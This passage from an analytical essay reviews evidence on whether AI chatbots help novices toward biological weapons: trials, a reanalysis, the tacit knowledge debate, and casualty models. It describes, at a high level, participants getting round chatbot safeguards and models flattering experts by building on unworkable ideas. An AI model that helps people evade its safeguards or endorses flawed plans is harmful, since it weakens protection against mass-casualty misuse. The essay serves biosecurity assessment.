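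An employee of SecureBio, where several of the researchers worked, wrote that people in the field often have evidence they think would be dangerous to publish, but acknowledged that anyone who had misinterpreted such evidence would still be wrong. 1a3orn replied that people who want new laws based on secret evidence should be especially careful with the evidence they do show, and should invite critics to work with them. The employee doubted that it is unusual to base security laws on secret evidence, but thought 1a3orn's suggestions were valuable.

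The audit's central point still holds, since none of the published experiments it examined showed that chatbots helped people more than other sources did. Its description of the policy paper is less fair. Seger and colleagues wrote that current models had arguably not reached the critical threshold, and they recommended risk assessments before release but did not recommend banning existing models. But they also called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could pose extreme risks. Readers could reasonably ask for better evidence for a claim about models that were perhaps a year away.

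The hackathon team's forecast that models would soon know much more has held up well. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe a study in which 46 biology and biosecurity experts predicted that AI wouldn't match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030. Later tests found that it already had. This later gain in knowledge doesn't make the 2023 exercises evidence of uplift, however.

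### Citations in 2025 and 2026

In the same textbook chapter, two years after the audit, Grey and Segerie begin a paragraph with the sentence "Empirical studies demonstrate AI enabled biorisks." Their two examples are the drug-discovery experiment and the classroom exercise.

The drug-discovery experiment doesn't fit that sentence, because it was about chemicals and didn't test the risk to anyone. Grey and Segerie call the molecules "potentially toxic", but then describe some of them as "more deadly than known chemical weapons". Nobody can know that a molecule is deadly if it has never been made. An accurate version would be "which a model predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons".

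They treat the classroom exercise better, explaining in a footnote that the students had heard experts discuss biological risks, that some had got round safeguards, and that turning the information into a pathogen would still take laboratory skills. But the footnote wrongly attributes to the students a way of getting round safeguards that Soice and colleagues don't describe.

The next paragraph goes further and reports that, as of late 2024, a US national security commission had found no meaningful increase in risk compared with the internet. The page as a whole is fairly balanced, but someone who reads only the first sentence of each paragraph, or copies the two references into another paper, will think researchers have demonstrated the risk.

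Papers still cite the exercises. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists both MIT papers in its references, as does *Forbidden Science* (2025), a paper on testing when models refuse scientific questions. *Forbidden Science* gives the hackathon paper's title without the word "future", which the researchers had added to correct a misunderstanding.

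Counting such references is a poor way to measure influence, because a paper may cite a study to criticise or improve on it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also cites the hackathon paper, and its own study of novices included the control group that the hackathon had lacked.

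## Controlled trials of whether AI helps novices

The novice scenario assumes that a person with a chatbot would get further than the same person with a search engine, but the MIT exercises didn't make that comparison. The same person can't learn a task for the first time under both conditions, so researchers randomly assign many people to two groups. One group gets AI and the internet, and a control group gets the internet alone. Random assignment tends to make the groups alike in skill and motivation, so a large enough difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

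### The first trials

RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI published the first well-known studies of this kind in early 2024. RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some without, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on questions about creating a biological threat. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, GPT-4 improved their accuracy mildly at most, and chance could easily explain the difference. The experts seemed to gain more, scoring 0.88 points higher out of ten for accuracy with GPT-4, compared with 0.25 for the students.

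In December 2024 Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They found that the research was young, often speculative and weak in method, and that it did not suggest an immediate risk from the models of the time. Part of this is now out of date. Researchers have since run larger and more careful trials, and newer models clearly help novices with biology on a computer, though it is much less certain whether that help carries over to a laboratory. The review's call for a clear threat model and a sound way of testing it is still good advice.

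### Biology at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, provides the clearest evidence of uplift. The study gave 57 novices difficult questions and coding tasks from eight collections. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, switching between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

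AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and they did better with AI on seven of the eight collections. On a test about human pathogens, for instance, the average score rose from 10% to 41%.

The researchers also describe novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate", but 17 divided by 5 is only 3.4. The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, as the label on its confidence interval shows. Odds compare the chance of a right answer, p, with the chance of a wrong one:

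odds = p / (1 − p)

At 5% accuracy, the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which converts back to an accuracy of 0.219 / 1.219, or about 18%. That fits the reported rise to over 17%, since the 5% is rounded. If accuracy itself had been multiplied by 4.16, it would have reached about 21%.

The two measures are fairly close here because right answers were rare, but they can be much further apart. If the control group's accuracy were 50%, the same odds ratio would mean a rise to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

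The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also gives an odds ratio, from a study that asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute doesn't give the success rates, so the increase could have been from 10% to 34%, for example, or from 50% to 82%.

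In the February study, AI made no clear difference on one collection, a long virology design task. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. The researchers think this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If so, much of AI's advantage may come from finding the right source, so people who already have it would gain less. But participants in this part of the study also received incomplete instructions, and some models refused to help.

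Other weaknesses limit how far the results support a misuse scenario. The scores on written questions come from only ten people. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, but the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Participants knew when they were working without AI and may have tried less hard then.

The researchers also report that 89.6% of the participants who used AI gave no sign of difficulty getting round safeguards, though some may still have had difficulty.

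### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Answering questions about cells is very different from keeping them alive, but few laboratory studies had tested whether AI helps novices, and those were short or had no more than ten participants. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger study, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

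The 153 participants had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They were therefore closer to the novices described in company thresholds, who have some technical background, than to those in many papers, who have none.

Participants spent 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory over eight weeks. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and gave them no laboratory training except in safety. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before they were randomly assigned to a group. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The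 staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The tasks were harmless proxies for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that can't reproduce by itself. The main measure was how many people completed all three. The percentages for the separate tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's own summary.

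| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference on the cell task came closest, and the AI group completed that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). This is only weak evidence, because with many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance.

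### What nine successes can show

Only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the control group's.

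Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, far higher rates than they observed. Given the observed rates, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

They also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which gave them more successes to analyze because more people had passed the separate tasks than the whole core sequence. The model estimated that novices are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind if they have AI. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the same model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. The upper limit of 2.62 is coincidentally the same as the one for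 the core sequence, but it applies to a single typical task. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so its result is less convincing than that of a planned analysis.

The AI group also got further through the work. Hong and colleagues split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

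Eight weeks with the best models of the time produced no detectable gain in finished work, which supports doubts about the novice scenario. But AI users got further and might have finished with more time, so the results don't settle the question. They do rule out the strongest version of the scenario, in which a chatbot turns a beginner into a competent virologist. A tenfold uplift would have meant about 50 successes in the AI group, and there were four. A doubling is still possible, and it could matter if a single success would kill many people.

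### How the trial differed from an attack

The success rates overstate what a lone attacker could do. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory. Participants didn't have to buy materials or hide what they were doing, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. The DNA task was also simpler than the one an attacker would face.

In other ways, the trial may have understated how much AI can help a determined person. Participants worked four hours a day, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask anyone for help. Many in the AI group made limited use of the chatbots, and 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a chatbot find the fault.

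In the AI group, heavy chatbot users were no more successful at keeping cells alive than light users. But the UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies, novices who interacted more with a model during an experiment were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for those studies, so the disagreement is hard to interpret.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Like the control group, someone reading a misuse scenario imagines a chatbot's help without having to rely on it at a laboratory bench.

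### Right hands, wrong plan

The trial's results seemed to support the view that the need for tacit knowledge protects the public from novices. The AI group failed despite having a chatbot with extensive knowledge of biology, so perhaps they lacked practical skill. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, tested this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by examining the AI group's chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task.

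Before doing any work by hand, participants had to decide which pieces of DNA to join and which method to use. This can be done entirely on a computer, so a chatbot ought to be especially useful for it. In the original data, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials seemed to have chosen the right ones. Only 12 then completed the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, including wrong ones. The notebooks showed which pieces they used. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination, and four others had the right pieces but the wrong method. The remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked.

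| People counted | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the AI group | 12 of 77 | 16% |
| Those who requested any materials | 12 of 60 | 20% |
| Those who used the right pieces of DNA | 12 of 33 | 36% |
| Those who also used the right method | 12 of 29 | 41% |

The same 12 people succeeded in every row, and only the denominator changes. Of the novices with AI, 16% completed the whole task. Of the novices with a sound plan, 41% managed the handwork, which is a better test of whether a lack of tacit knowledge stopped them.

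The higher figure, 41%, may be too high for the group as a whole. People who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful at the bench, and those who chose the wrong DNA might have failed there even with the right DNA. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore present 41% as an upper figure.

Of the 65 people who didn't complete the task, 17 never requested materials, 31 ended up with a plan that couldn't work, and 17 failed despite having a workable plan. A lack of practical skill, or bad luck, stopped more than half of the people who had a workable plan, but bad plans stopped more people overall.

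Many of those plans followed bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, recalls in *Bio hazards* (2026), an article on AI and bioterrorism, that the chatbots would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so they think future trials could find more uplift.

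If all 60 people who requested materials had been given a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group. This rough calculation rests on a generous assumption, for the reasons above, but it shows how the models' errors could have hidden a real benefit.

The recoding covers only the AI group, so it doesn't measure uplift. It also raises a doubt about the intermediate steps. If the original data overstate how many AI users had the right materials, they may do the same for the control group, and correcting both could widen or narrow the difference between the groups.

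### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University and has recorded oral histories of cold-war weapons programmes, thinks tacit knowledge is a much larger barrier than most warnings about AI assume. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Soviet institute that had designed an anthrax weapon sent the instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff couldn't make the weapon until a team of its designers came to work beside them. They needed five years to succeed, and spent much of that time adapting the process to local equipment and conditions. The staff were professionals with government support and far better instructions than a novice could expect.

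She uses "tacit knowledge" to mean more than manual skill. Some of it is spread across a team, so no member has all of it and it tends to be lost when the team breaks up. Some of it lies in how an organisation arranges its work. Even error-free instructions from a chatbot don't provide this knowledge, and a user without training can't recognise any errors the instructions do contain.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio object that people use “tacit knowledge” for skills of very different difficulty. They say that handling liquids or keeping equipment sterile takes days to learn with a supervisor and weeks without one, that learning to follow a procedure from start to finish takes weeks to months, and that learning to work out why an experiment has failed in a way nobody has described before takes years. They accept that this last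 skill is a barrier, but they think the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills.

Basic skills in biology are common. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and note that thousands of students, some still at school, enter a yearly competition in engineering living things. Most of these people had help from teachers, though, which someone planning an attack in secret wouldn't have.

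The Active Site trial provides some evidence for both sides. Using only the internet, more than half of the control group learned to keep human cells alive. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. The result therefore supports the claim that novices can pick up basic skills. But fewer than one in five participants in either group assembled the DNA or produced the virus.

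The reanalysis came after Ouagrham-Gormley wrote, and it fits one of her arguments well. Novices followed wrong advice, apparently because they couldn't tell it was wrong. But this barrier gets weaker as models improve, because there are fewer mistakes for novices to catch. Her points about teams and organisations don't depend on the quality of the advice in the same way.

The two sides are also considering different tasks. Jia and colleagues mainly ask whether a newcomer could carry out the laboratory procedures for producing a pathogen. Ouagrham-Gormley considers everything needed for a working weapon, including producing the pathogen in quantity, keeping it stable, and releasing it. She complains that most assessments cover only the first stage. The Active Site trial covers part of that stage, so it can't show whether someone who succeeded there would fail later. A scenario that runs from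 a chatbot conversation to mass deaths has to account for the later stages she describes as well as the laboratory work.

### Why virology scores don't settle the question

Papers often support the novice scenario with scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions SecureBio developed about solving problems in virology experiments. According to *Bio hazards*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took. Novices with AI scored 28% in the February study, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help.

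Novices could beat experts, but they did far worse than the models alone. This is partly because the latest models are newer than the ones the novices used, but the novices also lost much of the benefit of the models they had. On a different test, of molecular biology, the February study found that AI alone scored 49% and novices with AI only 25%.

Hong and colleagues suggest this is because experts write the questions on these tests in technical language and include the facts that matter, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it properly, and judge whether the answer makes sense. A model could score 100% on the written questions and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

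In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test with 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. The paper notes that routine laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. Existing tests may miss this because they use charts and images that scientists selected for publication. The new test should give a better idea of what AI can do in a laboratory, but it still measures the AI and not the person using it.

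The test scores and the trial gave different results, and both may be misleading. Tests may exaggerate how much a model can help a novice, while the trial may understate how much it could help someone practised at using chatbots. Torres is especially interested in testing such "AI power users". Many people have also had another year of practice with chatbots since the trial.

### Skilled users

Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more worried about skilled attackers than about novices. A disgruntled virologist already has the practical skills and can recognise bad advice, so even modest help from AI could be enough. There are far fewer such people than novices. According to the article, attacks are very rare even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine a year.

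*Bio hazards* reports that in Anthropic's trials, PhD biologists using its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than people with only the internet. Every plan still contained at least one error that would have made the experiment fail. When an expert suggested something unworkable, the models often enthusiastically developed the idea instead of proposing an alternative.

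These trials tested written plans, so they show that AI can help experts but not that the experts would succeed in a laboratory, where they might correct errors in the plans or discover new ones. Laboratory trials with experts are harder to arrange. One of the Active Site trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success is hard to define when the research is new. Such trials also need closer supervision, since the participants could do real damage with what they learn.

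### The chemical scenario

All of these trials are about biology, so their results can't simply be applied to the many misuse scenarios that involve a chemical weapon. Making a nerve agent doesn't involve keeping cells alive or assembling DNA, so AI might help a chemical attacker more or less than it helped participants in the Active Site trial.

The UK AI Security Institute tests chemistry with more than 280 questions that models answer by themselves. Like the virology scores, the results are evidence about what models know, and they have the same limits. Active Site mentions chemical synthesis as a skill that future trials could cover. Until researchers publish a comparable trial in chemistry, an author who opens with a novice making a chemical weapon should not cite the biological trials as direct evidence for or against that claim.

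Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo also suggests that releasing a chemical effectively may matter more than making it. In the Transformer article, the biosecurity researcher David Manheim argues that the cult failed to work out where and how to release the sarin. If he is right, a trial of chemical synthesis would miss the step that limited deaths in the best-known real case.

### Safeguards without proof

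AI companies changed their assessments before the trial's results came out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added safeguards during 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models could help novices. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with the stricter protections it uses for models that might help with biological weapons.

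The companies acknowledged how little they knew. According to Transformer, Anthropic was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". The company added that it had a limited understanding of who the attackers might be and what they could do, partly because governments restrict the information.

They acted anyway because models now matched or outperformed experts on most biology tests, so they could no longer rule out danger in their usual way, by showing that models scored below experts.

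A laboratory trial could provide better evidence, but not before a model is released. METR's post explains that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The post therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for the models released in between. This works for models that a company runs itself, because the company can tighten the filters if a trial finds a danger, but it doesn't work for open models.

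The post also argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good filters take months to build and improve with use. But early safeguards sometimes block requests from honest scientists. Ouagrham-Gormley is wary of policies that begin with the worst case, and wants regulators to study how scientists actually use AI before they write rules. A company can combine the two positions by building and testing a filter while the evidence is uncertain, and deciding how strict to make it as trial results come in.

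A company that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger hasn't found that the danger exists. Researchers who cite such a decision in the opening of a paper can fairly write that Anthropic judged the risk serious enough to add protections, but not that it found its model helps novices make weapons.

Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026. Torres noted that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but incorrect DNA sequences, which might make them more helpful to novices.

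## Risk models and expert forecasts

A trial can measure how much AI helps with part of an attack, but companies and governments also want to know how many attacks to expect. To estimate this, researchers split the novice scenario into parts, assign a number to each part and multiply the numbers. Two such estimates, for AI models of roughly similar ability, were 12,000 and about 100,000 extra deaths a year. Much of the gap comes from the assumption about how deadly the epidemic would be, which a storyteller can leave vague.

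### The biorisk chain

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024), a paper on how governments could assess AI's effect on deliberate biological attacks, uses a model called the biorisk chain. It has six steps:

1. Insight: someone forms the intent to do harm.
2. Idea: they choose a method and make a plan.
3. Sequence: they obtain the biological data they need.
4. Biosystem: they create the physical pathogen.
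5. Testing: they check that it harms living things.
6. Dispersal: they release it.

Each scenario has two versions, one without AI and one with it. Each version has a probability and a severity, and AI increases the risk if it raises either without lowering the other by as much. For example, AI increases the risk if an attacker with a week to find a piece of information would fail with only a search engine but succeed with a chatbot as well.

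The paper rates the chance of success as high for the first three steps, low for creating and testing the pathogen, and medium for dispersal. It gives no numerical estimates because the data don't exist. A chatbot can't add much to a step that people nearly always complete, so its help would matter most in the last three steps.

The "high" rating for the first step makes sense only because forming an intent takes no money or skill. Very few people do it. For a worked example, it is easier to start with someone who is already considering an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this person's chances at the six steps are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5:

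0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00256, or about 1 in 390

If AI makes the third step certain, the result rises only to 1 in 313. If AI instead raises the fourth step from 0.1 to 0.5, the result rises fivefold, to 1 in 78. But even if AI made the fourth step certain, more than 97% of these people would still fail. About half would fail before testing, and 95% of the rest would fail at testing or dispersal.

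This multiplication is correct only if each number is the chance that someone who has passed all the earlier steps will pass the next one. Suppose that one person in ten can create the pathogen and one in ten can test it. If the two abilities are unrelated, one person in a hundred can do both, but if the same people have both abilities, one in ten can, and the chance of completing the whole chain is ten times higher.

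The effect of AI changes too. Suppose AI helps another 40% of people create the pathogen, but they all fail at the next step, which is testing it. The chance of an attack then stays the same, whereas the same help raised it fivefold when the abilities were unrelated.

The number of people who try also matters. If ten people a year consider an attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.00256)¹⁰ ≈ 2.5%

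With the fivefold help, it is 12%. With a hundred people a year, it is 23% without AI and 72% with it.

Probability and consequence can also affect each other. The paper's example is an attacker who contaminates a salad bar with salmonella to keep people from voting. A more dangerous strain would be harder to get and would make people sicker, but it might also prompt a stronger public health response that limits the harm.

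### A model of lone attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), of the AI governance non-profit GovAI, puts numbers on a similar chain. His model covers epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are started by individuals or groups of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. This excludes Aum Shinrikyo, which had too many members working on weapons, and anthrax letters like those of 2001, which can't start an epidemic.

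The model multiplies six inputs:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a well-equipped laboratory.
- O is the share of those who could also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as getting materials and avoiding the police.
- R is the share who would try in a given year.
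- E is the chance that a release starts an epidemic.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti then asks what would happen if a future AI system passed two tests. In one, a controlled trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In the other, graduates make attack plans with AI's help, and expert judges rate the plans satisfactory. The Active Site trial, which used models from mid-2025, found no gain like the one in the first test, so Righetti's calculation applies to a possible future system. The calculation doesn't account for any new safeguards.

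| Input | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (L) | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Could overcome other obstacles (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |
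| Resulting releases per 1,000 years | 5.9, rising to 11.7 | 1.6, rising to 34.3 | 0.5, rising to 10.4 |

The last row is the product of the others. (Righetti labels O in his summary tables as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but uses it in his calculation as the share who succeed.) In total, releases rise from 8 to 56 per 1,000 years. Righetti thinks about 20% of releases would start an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 1.1%.

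His own results are almost the same. He gave each input a range instead of a single value and sampled from those ranges 100,000 times. The yearly chance rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion.

Without AI, most of the risk in the table comes from biologists with PhDs, although they are by far the smallest group. With AI, most of it comes from science graduates. The model therefore supports concern about novices with science degrees, but only if AI passes demanding tests.

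### Where the inputs came from

Righetti estimated the inputs from past cases, comparisons with other activities, a survey and interviews with experts. The first input is the easiest to estimate, because governments record how many degrees are awarded. For the obstacles outside the laboratory, he looked at a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these attempts, 45% succeeded, but individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in only 10 of 48. He also looked at 23 elaborate robberies, of which only five failed.

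To check how long attackers might keep trying, he made much more distant comparisons, looking at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He settled on a rule that about half give up each time the required effort doubles. If most would-be attackers quit within a few months, AI has to speed up the work a great deal to make a difference.

Willingness to attack was especially hard to estimate. A review of past cases found about two science graduates in 30 years who might have tried to start an epidemic if they could have. Righetti converted this to 0.01 attempts per million people a year. From 32 known plots against American presidents, he calculated a rate of about 0.1 per million. His figure for science graduates, 0.03, is between the two. Experts and forecasters in the survey gave answers from 0.01 to 100 per million, and he thought some had misunderstood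 the question.

The 20% chance that a release starts an epidemic comes from multiplying three guesses: a 40% chance that a known virus could do it, a 50% chance that the attacker picks the right one, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounded up. The guesses rely heavily on private conversations with experts, so readers can't check them. He estimated the number of deaths from records of natural epidemics, some going back to 1600.

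Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were a yearly chance of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, and expected deaths of 2,000 without AI and 8,000 with it. These are close to Righetti's estimates, but the reviewers had read his draft first, which may have influenced them. The medians also don't show how strongly the reviewers disagreed. For several inputs, one reviewer's whole range was above another's.

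### Changing one input

The table relies on Righetti's assumption that AI would make graduates and other people more capable and also twice as willing to try, because an attack would seem more likely to work. Without the increase in willingness, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise to 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Nearly half of the increase therefore comes from a guess about motives, which no laboratory trial can test.

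Righetti also varied the inputs for science graduates. Raising only their laboratory success rate to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to one in a million left expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both increased expected deaths to more than 100,000 a year.

Righetti first estimated that about 20% of novices could overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory. Several reviewers pointed out that novices who can make a virus are probably unusually capable or determined, so more of them would overcome these obstacles. He writes that he raised the figure to 50% for this reason, but his table uses 26%. With 50%, the yearly chance with AI would be about 2%.

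Dividing the extra deaths by the extra chance of an epidemic gives the death toll that his headline results imply:

12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths per epidemic

He entered a toll of 2.5 million in the model, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The two figures differ mainly because his headline results are medians, the middle values from the simulations, and a few enormous epidemics raise an average much more than a median. If the range is log-normal, a lopsided shape common in such models, its median is 1 million and its average is about 2.7 million.

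The same problem affects the 14,000 deaths. "Expected deaths" normally means an average, but 14,000 is a median, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. If that range is also roughly log-normal, the average is nearly 60,000. The headline figure may therefore be several times lower than the one Righetti's own inputs imply. (A cost-benefit analysis would normally use the average.)

### An estimate of 100,000 deaths

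*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum post written after Anthropic released Opus 4 in 2025, gives a much higher estimate. It considers the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download, that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The author expects, "with a lot of uncertainty", that such releases would kill about 100,000 more people a year than if only well-protected closed models had this ability.

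| | Righetti | Forum post |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths | A pandemic about as deadly as COVID-19 |
| Extra chance each year | 0.85 percentage points | "Somewhat more than 0.1%" |
| Deaths per event | 1.4 million (implied) | 30 million |
| Extra deaths each year | 12,000 | About 100,000 |

The post's death toll is higher than Righetti's, even though it assumes a smaller increase in the chance of an epidemic, because its pandemic is about 21 times as deadly as the one Righetti's headline results imply. If the extra annual chance were exactly 0.1 percentage points, pandemics that each killed 30 million people would cause an average of 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 a year from pandemics of that size alone would require an extra chance of 0.33 points. The author also allows for even deadlier pandemics and for copycats, since one widely reported attack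 could inspire others, as mass shootings do.

Part of the gap arises because Righetti reported medians rather than averages. With averages, the rough method above would give about 50,000 extra deaths a year, half the post's figure. His estimate also leaves out larger groups. When he assumes that AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus, he raises the average toll to 10 million and gets 52,000 deaths a year.

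Righetti's estimate is easier to examine because he explains each input. The post gives no calculation for its 0.1%, and one reader asked how the author had arrived at it. Another reader, citing Schneier's movie-plot threats, argued that terrorists could already do great damage in many simpler ways, yet hardly any try. The author replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify a probability this low.

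The author still didn't think that people worried about larger dangers should campaign against releasing these models. Open models help outside researchers study AI safety, and the author thought this research would probably save more lives by reducing the risk of AI escaping human control. Someone who considers that risk small could accept the same figure of 100,000 deaths and reach the opposite conclusion.

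### Asking experts for the answer

Researchers can also skip the chain of steps and ask people for the final probability. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. It asked them for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how their answer would change if AI had reached certain abilities by early 2026.

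The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, reports that there were 13 of these conditions. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The forecasters gave similar answers to the experts.

| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
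| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory checks on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The low figure in the last row is encouraging, but it depends on leading models staying closed.

In the middle two rows, the median estimate was slightly lower for half of all non-experts being able to make a virus than for a high score on a written test, even though the first would be far more alarming. The difference is too small to mean much, but it suggests that the experts were reacting more to the general idea of dangerous AI than to the details of each condition.

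The first two rows can be checked against each other. A consistent forecaster's overall estimate is an average of the estimates with and without the ability:

P(epidemic) = P(epidemic if AI has the ability) × P(AI has it) + P(epidemic if not) × P(AI doesn't have it)

An expert who estimated the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI had the ability can't have thought the ability more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. That fits the experts' forecast that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 was soon found to have matched them already, so by their own reasoning the experts should then have raised their estimates from 0.3% towards 1.5%.

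A later survey found no such rise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in connection with the Active Site trial. The median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the respondents were different and the question also covered outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. But it suggests that people are poor at predicting how their risk estimates would change if AI passed a test.

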